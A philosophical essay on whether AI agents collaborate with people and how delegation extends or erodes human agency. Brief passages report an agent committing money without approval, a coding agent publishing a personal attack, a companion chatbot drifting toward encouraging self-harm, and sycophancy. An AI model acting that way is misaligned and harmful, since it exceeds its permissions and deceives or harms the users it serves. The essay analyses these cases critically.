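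People can collaborate even when they are coerced. Salomone-Sehr accepts Bratman's example of the British prisoners of war who built the bridge over the River Kwai with the Japanese troops guarding them. But if a kidnapper ties a man up and drives him to New York in the trunk of a car, the man isn't acting together with the kidnapper, because his agency plays no part in the trip.

This is a low bar, perhaps too low for what most people mean by collaboration. A device would no longer need an intention about "us", but its contribution would still have to be an exercise of agency. Enactivists would deny that it is, though it probably would be under List and Pettit's definition. In case (c), the trip agent would even have the choreographer's job, since Ruth will be at the airport on Wednesday because of the itinerary it wrote.

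Anna Strasser relaxes the requirements differently. In workshop slides, Strasser (2024) complains that philosophers describe ideal cases that rarely occur in everyday life, and that their accounts leave out children, animals and artificial systems. *From tools to social agents* addresses this problem by allowing for asymmetric joint actions, in which the partners realise the relevant abilities in different ways and the artificial partner need only satisfy minimal conditions of agency and coordination. Unlike Salomone-Sehr's account, which relaxes the requirements for every participant, an asymmetric account can keep them unchanged for the human partner. In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel extend the idea to language models, suggesting that some exchanges with them may fall between mere tool use and proper social interaction.

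### Raking leaves, robbing a bank

The best-known argument that people and machines already collaborate concerns cars. In February 2016 one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. That May a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck, killing the man in the car, and Tesla said that the customer is always in control. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) argued that philosophers writing about such accidents had been too quick to assume that the machines act independently, and therefore to worry that nobody would be responsible. He proposed first examining what sort of agency the machines have.

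He distinguishes four grades of agency. Basic agency is the pursuit of a goal on the basis of representations, as when a simple robot roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and drops them in a bucket. Principled agency is also constrained by rules, like a footballer's. It becomes supervised agency when some authority, such as a referee, can stop the agent or take over. A responsible agent also understands criticism, and can either change its conduct or defend it on principles that others could recognise. An automated car drives to its destination within the traffic rules, and a passenger or an engineer can intervene, so it has supervised agency. It lacks responsible agency because it can't discuss its reasons.

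Supervision alone doesn't produce collaboration, on Nyholm's view. A small child playing with its toys under a parent's eye is doing something by itself. But if the parent tells the child to rake leaves, and watches to see that it rakes them properly, he thinks the two are gardening together, even though the child does most of the work. What has changed is who set the goal. The argument then runs:

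1. An automated car has supervised agency.
2. It doesn't choose its own journeys. Someone who needs groceries sets the destination, and designers and lawmakers set the standards of safety.
3. When one agent works under another's supervision towards a goal that the other has set, the two act together.
4. So the car acts together with the people who direct and supervise it.
5. When a responsible agent directs a joint action with one that can't be responsible, the responsible agent answers for what they do.
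6. So people answer for what the car does.

Nyholm supports the fifth step of his argument with the example of a bank robbery. An adult starts and supervises the robbery, while a child carries the gun and does most of the work, yet nobody hesitates to blame the adult. Nyholm extends the argument to military robots, whose goals come from commanding officers. He limits it to machines that people can stop or update, and accepts that a machine no longer under human control would not be collaborating with anybody.

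On the main reply, the car does have supervised agency, but only as a minimal agent, one that pursues goals on the basis of representations but can't be morally responsible, and the third premise is false. If Gilbert is right, acting together creates obligations, so something that can't have obligations can't act together with anyone. If Searle is right, we-intentions are biological, so no machine qualifies. Bratman's account gives the car the best chance. Suppose a passenger tells the car to take her home. She intends to use the car to get home, and the car, if it intends anything, intends to drive to an address. Neither needs to intend that they drive home together for the car to do its job well. Shapiro's chain of command doesn't help, because it changes only how the subplans come to mesh.

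On this alternative, the passenger is using an agent as an instrument, as people have long done. They ride horses, send dogs to find drugs and keep cats to control mice. Breeders, trainers and handlers have duties of care that fit what they can control and foresee, and we can explain those duties without regarding the animals as colleagues. In the bank robbery, the adult likewise uses the child as an instrument.

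The reply seems right about the car, and it also suggests why raking leaves was such a persuasive example. A four-year-old raking leaves with her father often intends that they rake the leaves, and will protest if he goes indoors. The example shows that a junior partner under supervision can act jointly, but this depends on the child's intention, which the car, as far as anyone can tell, does not have.

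The comparison with working animals proves less. Someone can be an instrument and a partner at once, like Aristotle's look-out man, who presumably also sailed the ship with the pilot. Only the argument about intentions rules out the car as a partner, and that argument works only if acting together requires a shared intention. If Salomone-Sehr is right that it doesn't, Nyholm could still conclude that the car and the passenger act together, but in a sense of "together" that also covers the prisoners on the River Kwai.

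Whether such a car is an instrument or a partner matters less for blame than for the passenger's own agency. Both sides hold that people are responsible for what such cars do, and they ask similar questions to find out which people. But the passenger drives home by means of the car if it is an instrument, whereas getting home is only partly her own doing if it is a partner.

Ruth didn't watch the booking and couldn't have stopped the payment, so if anyone supervised the agent, it was the company that runs it. Nyholm is willing to say that engineers supervise a system when they monitor it and update its software. That is a generous use of the word, since they may review what the system did only long afterward.

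### Against the word "collaboration"

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson would prefer not to call machines collaborators. *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), a summary from CASSIS, a research centre in Bonn, sets out their case. They hold that collaborators have similar status, or behave as if they do, meaning that each is capable of comparable intentional action, moral agency or responsibility. In their view, a machine lacks this status and stands in a relation of heteronomy to people, which means it may be quite independent in choosing means, but at least one human always chooses its ends.

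The requirement of similar status looks too strong if it includes responsibility, since the father and the four-year-old rake the leaves together without sharing that status. Working for ends that someone else has set doesn't prevent collaboration either, or few employees would ever collaborate. An employee can choose whether to adopt the firm's ends as her own, and perhaps heteronomy means lacking that choice. But then the argument depends on the lack of choice and no longer needs the requirement of similar status.

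Their political point is better. The person who chooses the machine's ends may not be the person who works with it, and their interests may differ. They argue that AI at work is primarily an extension of capital, not labour, because the employer will usually own the "co-worker". Suppose Ruth's university provides the trip agent. Marta might mention over coffee that the travel budget is about to shrink and that Ruth should book now. The agent will tell her this only if the university allows it. Calling it a colleague encourages Ruth to expect it to be loyal to her, though nobody has arranged for it to be.

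Chirag Shah and Lynda Tamine made a similar complaint about information seeking in 2025. *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* quotes them as saying that talk of human–AI collaboration misrepresents the interaction and obscures questions of agency, accountability and labour. Ben Shneiderman, who wrote that paper, wants to change the interface as well as the vocabulary. He would place a panel of visible choices (goal, style, tone, format) beside the blank chat box, partly because a panel doesn't suggest that there is a person behind it. This would probably reduce the misunderstanding, but it leaves open whether a system that works for days on a vague request is acting more like a partner than a panel.

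### The trip agent, condition by condition

Evans, Robbins and Bryson wrote in 2023, and the reply to Nyholm is older. AI agents now ask questions, keep notes between sessions and change a plan when the user objects. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) examines these agents for the purposes of tort law, which governs compensation for harm, using an earlier list of Bratman's conditions for what he called shared cooperative activity. The parties must intend to act together, have subplans that refer to each other's contributions, respond to each other, be committed to persisting, and have common knowledge of all this. Yao holds that AI agents create a "functional illusion" of such activity. They break a user's goal into steps, adjust to feedback and keep track of a long exchange, and users respond by trusting them and checking less. But the agents, Yao argues, have no we-intentions or commitments and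 can't take part in common knowledge.

Yao cites a 2004 paper for these denials, so they rest on a view of what machines are rather than on tests of recent ones. Other researchers would set the standard by behaviour. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, reports that the computer scientist Barbara Grosz proposed building a computer team member that behaves so well over the long term that its teammates don't notice it isn't human. Grosz would count that as success, while Yao would presumably call it a convincing illusion. But a functionalist, who identifies an intention by the role it plays, can't easily call something an illusion if it plays the whole role. So it matters how much of that role present agents play, and Bratman's three conditions are a convenient way to assess this.

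In case (d), the agent works on Ruth's trip over three days. It asks whether she cares more about price or time. It finds that one line runs through Cologne and asks if she would like to stop there. When she mentions a dinner on Wednesday, it drops the evening flight and suggests an early train on Tuesday or a late one that night.

*Each intends that they organise the trip.* In case (c) Ruth doesn't meet this condition, whatever the machine is like. She wants a trip to turn up in her inbox, and has no intention about what she and the software will do together. In case (d) she may well have such an intention, but it is harder to say whether the agent does. It has a goal, and its plan includes Ruth, since it waits for her answers before it books. An intention that they organise the trip should also lead it to help Ruth with her part, for example by reminding her that her identity card expires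 in April, and to stop looking for hotels if she finds one herself. An agent could do all this, and a functionalist might then grant it the intention. A critic can reply that a goal of getting Ruth to Ghent, together with a record of what she is likely to do, would produce the same behaviour. Bratman's reply to Velleman doesn't help distinguish the intention from such a goal, because it lets people intend a joint outcome partly by predicting one another.

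*They intend to do it because of both intentions, by way of subplans that mesh.* In case (c), the agent's subplans fit everything in Ruth's calendar but clash with the dinner she forgot to enter, and there was no readiness, or at least no occasion, to repair the fit. Case (d) comes much closer to meeting the condition. The agent gives up its flight because of her dinner, and Ruth, once she has chosen Tuesday, moves a class because of the train. The agent does most of the adjusting, which Shapiro's version permits. The condition could still fail because of a subplan that Ruth would reject if she knew of it, such as a hidden preference for hotels that pay commission.

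*All this is common knowledge.* In case (c) Ruth doesn't know what the agent is doing, and it doesn't know about the dinner. In case (d) most of the plan is in the written exchange, which both parties can refer back to. But Ruth can't see any instructions the maker has given, and she may wonder whether the other party has any intention for her to know about.

So case (c) meets none of the conditions. Case (d) goes a good way towards meeting the second and third, but meets the first only on a fairly relaxed view of what an intention is. It still comes closer to collaboration than a car driving to an address does. The same agent could be at work in both cases, so the result depends on the exchange as much as on the software.

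Greater capability alone therefore doesn't necessarily make a machine more of a collaborator. An agent that can work for a week without asking anything has fewer occasions to fit its plans to someone else's than one that has to ask every hour. If companies sell agents mainly on how little attention they need, the more capable ones may well be used as in case (c).

Gilbert's test gives a clearer result: the software does not qualify as a collaborator, even in case (d). Ruth decides on the second evening not to go to Ghent and closes the window without telling the software. If she had been planning the trip with Marta, she would have owed her at least a message. Hardly anyone thinks she owes the software one, or that she needs its agreement to withdraw. She might scold it for a bad booking, but people also scold printers, and the entitlement to rebuke that interested Gilbert is mutual.

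### Tool use, joint planning and drift

Yao classifies the relation between a person's plan and what the system does, rather than sorting machines into tools and partners. There are three main classes. In pure tool use, the person controls each step, as with a calculator or a search query. In joint planning, one side provides the direction and the other works out or carries out the steps. Usually the human sets the objective and the agent designs the means, but these roles can be reversed, as when lawyers filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. In autonomous drift, the agent changes its own subgoals or takes unchecked steps without consulting the user, and ends up outside any plan she could have endorsed.

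A case from March 2026 shows how joint planning can go wrong. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least some meetings. While he slept, it wrote to people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman, and by morning it had agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao doesn't count this as drift, which would need a new aim, because the sponsorship was a means to what Heyneman wanted, even though he had never accepted that means. Yao's main example of drift, drawn from lawsuits against the company Character Technologies, is a chatbot companion that moves over many conversations towards encouraging a vulnerable user to harm himself, though nobody asked it to.

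An incident can change class partway through. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about the work, which is joint planning. Yao thinks the interaction shifted towards drift when the agent wrote the attack. Courts should therefore classify the harmful step rather than the whole episode. They should use the log to check whether a human set an overall objective, whether a chain of subgoals connects it to the step, whether the step stayed within the agent's declared scope and permissions, and whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary, such as an irreversible or legally consequential act, without asking for confirmation.

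Ruth's Wednesday flight is easy to classify as joint planning with a missing confirmation. The flight served an objective she had set, and she had given the agent her card. But a non-refundable payment is hard to reverse, so the agent should arguably have asked first. After the booking the roles reverse, because the agent has chosen the itinerary and Ruth carries it out.

The classification has some problems. Requiring step-by-step control for tool use would again exclude the camera and the sheepdog. Yao also labels joint planning "AI–human collaboration" while denying that it is real collaboration, which is what Evans, Robbins and Bryson object to. And the division of labour in which the human controls the "what" and the agent the "how" is less clear than it sounds, as Ruth's evening in Cologne showed. But classifying steps is better than classifying machines. People arguing about whether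 AI is a tool or a collaborator often assume that one answer must always hold for a system, but they don't assume this about a colleague, who may be a partner in the morning and simply pass on a file in the afternoon.

### Refusing and objecting

Mirsky, who works on robots that assist people, thinks obedience keeps machines from being good teammates. Mirsky's model is the guide dog, which is trained to disobey an order to cross the road when a car is coming. Mirsky describes a machine that disobeys intelligently as an active collaborator rather than a passive tool, and sets out five steps it must go through. The machine holds a standing objective, such as the handler's safety. It works out what the handler wants at the moment, and then how the handler plans to get it. It checks whether that plan fits both the standing objective and the handler's immediate goal. If there is a conflict, it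 mediates by asking, proposing something else or, if necessary, overriding the order.

Refusal alone doesn't make something a collaborator. A table saw that stops when it touches a finger refuses, in a sense, to go on cutting. The guide dog is more than a saw, but people still train it and use it for their own purposes, and the training includes the disobedience. It is useful to the handler because it doesn't always do as he says. Refusal isn't necessary either, if the prisoners on the River Kwai were building the bridge with their guards. A soldier who has no right to question an order can also carry it out together with the rest of the platoon.

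A machine's reason for refusing matters more than the refusal itself. If Ruth's agent declines to buy a ticket because its maker has blocked that seller, it is obeying the maker rather than her. If it instead writes that the last connection leaves her eleven minutes in Brussels, that she would miss her own talk if the first train ran late, and that an earlier one costs nine euros more, its objection is based on her plan. In a similar example from Mirsky, a guide robot could safely take the turn its handler asks for, but it recognises that the route leads to a crossing he can't manage and immediately proposes another way. To object like this, a system has to represent the other party's goal and plan, and find where the parts don't fit together. Doing so meets most of Bratman's second condition, so objections of this kind are good evidence of something approaching collaboration, though a blank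 refusal is not.

A lack of disagreement is also evidence about whether a machine is a collaborator. In 2025 OpenAI had to correct a version of ChatGPT that agreed with nearly everything. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called that version "too sycophanty and annoying". An assistant that approves whatever Ruth suggests gives her nothing to adjust her plans to. She might enjoy this and feel that they work well together, but she would in effect be planning alone.

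Someone who refuses may also have a claim to be heard. When Marta objects to the early train, Ruth has to take some account of it, if only because Marta won't board it. But Ruth may overrule the agent without giving a reason. Nyholm's responsible agents can refuse to give way, and he observes that this makes the parties more equal, since neither can simply command the other. Mirsky's levels of autonomy go as far as a machine that rejects its mission altogether. Such a machine would have left the team, and no engineer has yet found a way to make people accept that a machine's refusal counts for something, as they accept that Marta's does.

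### Between tool and collaborator

The arguments leave several roles open to a machine. It can be an agent that people use as an instrument, like a horse, which fits the car and the trip agent in case (c) well. It can be a subordinate in a hierarchy, as Nyholm proposes, though on the stricter accounts it would need an intention about the joint activity, and nobody has shown that cars have one. Or it can be the lesser party in an asymmetric joint action, which is the best description of case (d). Ruth intends that she and the agent organise the trip and adjusts her plans accordingly, while the agent does something similar enough for the work to proceed.

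An asymmetric partnership of this kind differs from an ordinary one in more than degree. When Ruth plans with Marta, either of them may notice that their plans no longer match, and either may care. The agent can notice this to some extent, but it may not care. If Ruth relies on it as she would on Marta, she will stop checking at the points where only she would mind the result.

Butterfill suggests that people can sometimes make a theory of shared intention true of themselves by trying to live by it, which bears on whether such a relation could grow into a full one. For example, two people might believe, perhaps wrongly, that they jointly intend to cook dinner. As they begin to hold each other to it, the intention becomes real enough to shape what they do. He contrasts them with rising dough, which has no view of the theory that predicts how it will rise. Ruth can do her half of this with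 the agent by telling it when her plans change and explaining why. The agent will answer as a partner would, but it learned to answer from what people have written to one another, so it would do this even if it had no more of a view of the theory than the dough has.

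## How a machine can extend a person's agency

A machine can increase what a person is able to do even if, like glasses or a bicycle, it has no views about anything. An AI agent could do this in three ways. It might become part of the person, so that its contribution counts as hers. It might stay separate and cooperate with her, at least in the loose sense in which the software cooperated with Ruth in case (d). Or the two might form a larger agent, with the person as one of its members. Each possibility has its own argument, and their effects on range and self-direction differ.

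### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into a pile. She can turn a shape in her imagination or press a button that turns it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 with the button. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a player had a brain implant that turned shapes as fast as the computer does, using it would surely be part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently, since the only difference seems to be that it is outside her skull. Philosophers call their general claim the parity principle: if we would readily call a process cognitive if it happened in someone's head, it is part of that person's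 cognition wherever it happens.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is about memory. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. Saying that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address would add a step to every explanation of what he does, and nobody adds a step about memory when explaining what Inga does. If a twin of Otto had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would walk to the wrong street, even though nothing inside his body was different.

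Clark and Chalmers count a resource as part of a person's mind only if the person relies on it in certain ways. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it would be relevant, can easily get the information in it, and automatically accepts what he reads. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, which is why it is there. Clark and Chalmers consider this last condition debatable, because people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

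"The Extended Mind" is mainly about minds, but it also draws a conclusion about agents: Otto himself is best seen as a system made up of his body and the notebook. If so, he finds the museum by using his own memory, and his range grows without anyone else's help. His self-direction probably grows too, since without the notebook he would have to ask somebody to take him, and go when it suited them.

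### Being connected to a thing

Clark held this view more firmly than Chalmers, judging by a footnote that explains the order of their names. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes a dispute between theorists of extended cognition, who accept it, and theorists of embedded cognition, who deny that anything in a person's environment is literally part of her mind. A common objection is that being coupled to a thing doesn't make it part of you. A rower depends on the water at every stroke, and the two affect each other continuously, but the water is not part of her.

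Clark and Chalmers can answer that their argument never rested on coupling alone. The notebook counts because it does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and the water does nothing like that for the rower. But this answer depends heavily on how similar notebooks and memories are, and Robert Rupert argued in 2004 that they are not similar enough. In people, old memories get in the way of new ones, and people remember information better if they produced it themselves. Notebooks show neither effect. Rupert thought that if the two follow different causal laws, putting them in one category explains almost nothing.

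Later defenders of the extended mind stopped insisting on the resemblance. According to *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024), these defenders hold that an outside resource can complement the brain by working differently from it. They also hold that integration comes in degrees, depending on how durable and reliable the resource is, how much the person trusts it and how closely it suits her in particular. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues instead that Rupert's criticism loses its force once an AI system replaces the notebook, because people's feedback reshapes the system and its output influences their thinking. But colleagues also shape each other's thinking, and this doesn't make one part of another's mind. The reply shows that AI is more active than a notebook, which makes it harder to regard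 as part of the user.

An embedded theorist would describe Otto's gain differently but needn't deny it. On either view, the notebook lets him set out for the museum when he likes, and it contains only what he put there.

Clark expects AI to extend people's minds in the same way. In an interview quoted by Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, he says that information stored outside the head is part of a person's extended mind if it is "properly integrated" with what the biological core knows. He thinks people will get used to this as they adopt more personalized AI. He also worries, New Scientist reports, that people who extend themselves with generative AI and other online services become vulnerable if those services stop working. In 1998 he and Chalmers had played down such interruptions, pointing out that Inga keeps her beliefs while asleep. But Inga's sleep affects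 only her own memory, whereas one power cut could disable the same service for many people. Clark and Chalmers also suggested that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious, morally, as interfering with the person. If AI can become part of people, a company that changes its product overnight may be interfering with its users in this way.

### Otto with an AI agent

Suppose Otto replaces his notebook with an AI agent. He tells it names, addresses and plans, and it repeats them when he asks. It also works out what he might enjoy on a free afternoon, chooses an exhibition and buys a ticket. The table shows whether each kind of work, remembering and choosing, meets the conditions that the notebook met.

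| Condition | Recalling what Otto told it | Choosing an exhibition for him |
|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without it | Yes, if he uses it every day | Yes, if he leaves most afternoons to it |
| He can get at the information easily | Yes, while the service works | Yes, while the service works |
| He accepts the result automatically | Usually | Only if he has stopped judging its choices |
| He accepted it in the past, and it is there for that reason | Yes | No, the choice is new to him |

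The agent serves as a memory about as well as the notebook does, provided it reports Otto's entries accurately. When it chooses for him, it fails the last condition, that he consciously endorsed the information in the past, because it is meant to find things he may not have thought of. Clark and Chalmers might let that pass, since they have doubts about the condition. But the case for counting the agent as part of Otto's mind would then rest more heavily on his accepting its output automatically, and that condition isn't well suited to a system with goals and initiative. Otto can safely accept whatever his notebook contains because he wrote it, but the agent's choices also depend on how its maker trained it and perhaps on which museums pay for bookings. If Otto thinks each choice over, he is treating it as advice, and the agent fails the condition of automatic acceptance. If he doesn't, the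 agent meets that condition, but he is letting someone else's judgement determine how he spends his afternoons.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe a similar problem with a smart racket that anticipates what a player intends and adjusts her stroke during a game in ways she isn't fully aware of. She may feel only an uninterrupted flow. On older accounts of extended cognition, the less a person notices a tool, the better integrated it is, so the racket would seem to be part of her. But when a tool can alter her actions in this way, effortless use is no longer good evidence that those actions are all hers.

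Something that is itself an agent may still extend a person's agency. Clark and Chalmers allow that a spouse, a secretary or a collaborator could hold some of a person's beliefs, and that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might even hold some of his desires. These people qualify because of what they keep for someone else. But when the waiter recommends a dish the customer has never tried, he is using his own judgement, and the customer can turn the suggestion down.

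So the same AI agent can be part of a person in some of its work and separate from her in other work. In case (d), the software resembled a collaborator because it raised questions and proposed things that Ruth hadn't considered. Those contributions cannot already be hers, but she can make them hers by thinking about them and agreeing.

### Licklider's division of labour

A person can do more with a partner who remains separate from him, as when two people carry a piano that neither could lift alone. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that computers would become such partners. He borrowed his title from biology, where a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it depend on each other to survive. He contrasted symbiosis with the "mechanically extended man" of earlier engineering, whose machines extended his arm or eye while he supplied all the direction. He also contrasted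 it with systems that engineers had failed to automate fully, where the remaining people were "there more to help than to be helped" and did whatever the machines couldn't.

In the partnership Licklider imagined, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle rare situations that no program covered. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. It could suggest a course of action or point out a flaw in someone's reasoning, but in diagnosis and in recognising what was relevant it would have "a clearly secondary status".

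Licklider's evidence that this would help came from observing his own work in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case he compared six experiments on how well people understand speech in noise, and no two experimenters had defined their measure in the same way. He spent hours calculating to make the data comparable, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He acknowledged that one person observing himself is a poor sample, and he had to scale the study down because record-keeping had become his main activity.

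Licklider's argument is mostly about range, since someone freed from the calculations could compare many more experiments. But he also noticed that his choice of what to attempt depended to an embarrassing extent on whether the clerical work was manageable. A machine that did this work would let him choose problems because they interested him, which would increase his self-direction as well as his range. The machine could do this without being part of him. It also wouldn't need to share an intention with him, so the benefit doesn't depend on how strictly one defines collaboration.

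It does depend on how the work is divided. Licklider wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he expected machines might eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions. In case (c), the agent has already taken over some of what he reserved for people. Ruth gave it a destination and a price limit, and it supplied the remaining criteria and judged the results. Clerical work is also harder to separate from thinking than his figure of 85 per cent implies. Tracing a railway line across a map is a fairly clerical task, but it made Ruth think of visiting her brother. Licklider might reply that seeing the line was what mattered, as with his graphs, and that a computer could draw the map for her. This seems right, but it means a good partner has to show a person more than its conclusions.

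### Paul's journey

Ruth's brother Paul lives in Cologne and would like to go to Ghent to hear her speak. He has a muscle disease, uses an electric wheelchair and can't type for more than a few minutes. To plan the journey, he has to find out which trains have a ramp, how far ahead he must book help with boarding, whether the station lifts are working and whether a hotel that advertises an accessible room has space beside the bed for a hoist. Most of these questions take one or two phone calls to answer. A personal assistant comes for four hours a day and spends most of that time helping him with washing, dressing and meals. Paul therefore travels about once a year, usually when a relative offers to arrange it.

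A traveller dictates his needs to an AI agent. The agent writes to the railway and the hotels, follows up when nobody answers, and gives him two workable plans. One is quicker, but the other allows more time to change trains at Brussels, where staff will be on the platform. He chooses the slower one and asks to stay an extra night.

Paul's range has clearly grown, because he can now make a journey that he couldn't have made otherwise. His self-direction has grown too, because he now decides which outings are worth the trouble, as his relatives used to. The same software reduced Ruth's self-direction in case (c) because it made choices that she would otherwise have made herself, whereas Paul wasn't in a position to make them. The same program can therefore extend one person's agency and diminish another's, depending on what each would have done without it.

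It also matters little that Paul does almost none of the work. The independent living movement, which disabled people lead, has long argued that people are independent when they are in charge of their lives, including the help they receive, even if they don't do everything themselves. On this view, using the agent makes Paul no less independent than employing someone to help him dress does. But the agent can't lift him onto the train, and he would probably give it up before he gave up his assistant.

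Help can also serve a person's ends without being an exercise of his agency. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives the example of a nurse caring for someone in hospital. The care is good for the patient by his own standards, but it is not his action, because it does not originate in his own capacities and sense of what matters. Paul would be closer to that patient than to a traveller if the software planned his week from his medical records and told him where to be, or if it silently left out every hotel it rated as difficult for him, as an overprotective relative might. Paul's case is strong because the end is plainly his and he chooses between real alternatives. It would be weaker for Otto, who may have trouble remembering what he asked for and so can't easily tell whether he got it.

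Paul's gain is less secure than Ruth's would be. If the service fails a week before the conference, Ruth can plan the trip herself in an afternoon, but Paul may have to stay at home. Clark's worry about services that stop working is therefore most serious for the people who gain the most agency from them.

### A person and a machine as one agent

Some acts belong to a group rather than to any one member, as when a court convicts someone or a firm builds a dam. List and Pettit devised their functional definition of agency for such groups, and *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* extends it to people working with AI. The paper argues that a person and a machine can form a collective agent, without shared consciousness, if their goals align, their abilities complement each other and their interaction is stable, with each adapting to the other over time. In one example, a radiologist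 looks for tumours with an AI system. She learns how to read its confidence levels and which errors it tends to make, and her feedback refines its output. Ruth and the software in case (d) probably don't form a collective agent, because three days' work on a single trip would hardly count as stable interaction.

The paper distinguishes such a hybrid from two more familiar arrangements. When several trading programs share data, each program is an agent but the group is not, whereas in a human body only the whole is an agent, not its cells. In a hybrid, the whole is supposed to be an agent while its human member remains one too and keeps control over the whole's goals.

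A standard objection, which philosophers call cognitive bloat, is that this view counts far too many things as part of the agent. A scholar writing an essay uses Google and Wikipedia throughout, and they contribute a great deal to it. If contributing is enough, their servers are part of whatever is doing the thinking, which seems absurd. The paper responds with a stricter test: a component belongs to the agent only if it is inseparable from how the system processes information and indispensable to what the system can do. That excludes Wikipedia in most cases, but it may also exclude the paper's own example, because a radiologist can read scans without the software. If the software counts as indispensable to the accuracy the two achieve together, then Wikipedia is also indispensable to the essay the scholar actually wrote, and the same objection applies.

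The claim that the human keeps control raises another difficulty. In the paper's hypothetical example, drones and human operators responding to a flood can either evacuate civilians or deal with a fire that threatens nearby buildings. The AI departs from its protocol to put evacuation first, which the paper treats as a sign that the whole system has agency. But if the operators could have overruled the AI and chose not to, the decision seems to be theirs. If they couldn't, they weren't in control when it mattered. The more firmly the human controls the goals, the less reason there is to speak of a larger agent rather than a person with very good equipment.

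Even if larger agents of this kind exist, it is unclear whose agency has grown. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* separates theories of the extended mind, which concern when a resource belongs to one individual's cognition, from theories of distributed cognition, which concern how cognitive work is divided among people, artefacts and established practices. A gain for the wider system may not reach any individual in it. In another example from the paper on hybrid agency, a hiring committee uses AI to screen applications. The training data contain old biases, the members stop questioning the ratings, and the committee ends up discriminating more than its members would have alone. The committee can presumably handle more applicants than before, so it can do more as a whole, but no member intended the discrimination.

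Being part of a larger system therefore extends what a person can do only to the extent that she can direct that system, just as a clerk does not become powerful by working for a powerful ministry. Her self-direction may fall even as the system becomes more capable. The radiologist's might rise if she decides when to rely on the software and it leaves her more time for the scans that puzzle her. But then she is gaining from a partner, as Licklider hoped, and the idea of a larger agent adds little to the explanation.

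### Finishing someone's sentence

Barandiaran and Almendros, the enactivists who concluded that language models are not agents, would object to calling the models partners. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". They allow that software that lets a model prompt itself brings it somewhat closer to being the source of its actions. They still think that such models change human agency more deeply than any earlier technology.

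Some of the ways a model can extend a person's agency are familiar. It can assist her as a subordinate would, or extend her thinking as pen and paper do. The term "midtended" agency, which combines "intended" and "extended", was coined for a further kind, in which an outside system that can itself generate text, images or code intervenes while a person is making something, and she takes the product as her own. The main example is writing. A writer produces sentences and also rereads them, keeping some and deciding that others aren't quite what she meant. With pen and paper, she does both herself. An autocomplete that draws on her earlier documents can take over some of the producing by offering the end of a sentence as she begins it. She may then find words on the screen that seem to be hers although she didn't write them.

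Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo place midtended activity between the processes inside a brain and conversation, in which people usually exchange complete remarks. It also differs from Otto's use of his notebook, which involves no suggestions. Their example doesn't involve computers. At a conference, someone says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is too... and can't find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker gladly accepts it. He already held the opinion and lacked only the word for it.

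Here the suggestion extends both his range and his self-direction, because it lets him say what he wanted to. For someone who often loses words after a stroke, that would be a considerable gain. But accepting a word doesn't prove that the speaker was looking for it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo gave ChatGPT nearly the same unfinished sentence, and it offered "dense and abstract for some readers". The speaker might well have accepted that too, and would then have expressed a milder opinion that attributes some of the difficulty to the readers. If he would have been equally happy with either ending, the suggestion settled what he thought as well as finding a word for him.

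Colleagues influence one another like this all the time, but a single AI model can influence millions of people by finishing their sentences. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that very few organisations can afford to train the most capable models, and that those organisations decide what the models learn. They contrast this with the age of the personal computer, when, they say, a fourteen-year-old hacker could do roughly what a large corporation could. That surely overstates what the hacker could do. But they also observe that AI agents need a lot of computing power to work well, and they expect the best ones to serve the rich while most people use cheaper versions. Someone with a cheap agent could then do more than she can today and still end up in a weaker position when she competes or bargains with people who have a better one.

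## How handing over planning can diminish a person's agency

A person can also lose agency when her machine does exactly what she asks and nobody else has a better one. Four arguments support this claim. They concern who chooses her ends, how she keeps her judgement, how far she depends on the company behind the machine, and what happens to people's influence over institutions once most people delegate. Suppose Ruth's old teacher, Hanna Leitner, has died, and Ruth wants to do something to honour her but has no clearer aim yet.

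### Planning also settles the end

People have some goals without a clear idea of what they require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* gives the examples of succeeding in a career and being loyal to friends. People have to make such goals more definite before they can look for means to them or rank the possible results. The common view that people first have a goal and then work out how to reach it fits other goals well. Millgram observes in *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, an interview about his work on practical reasoning, that bureaucracies take this view for granted.

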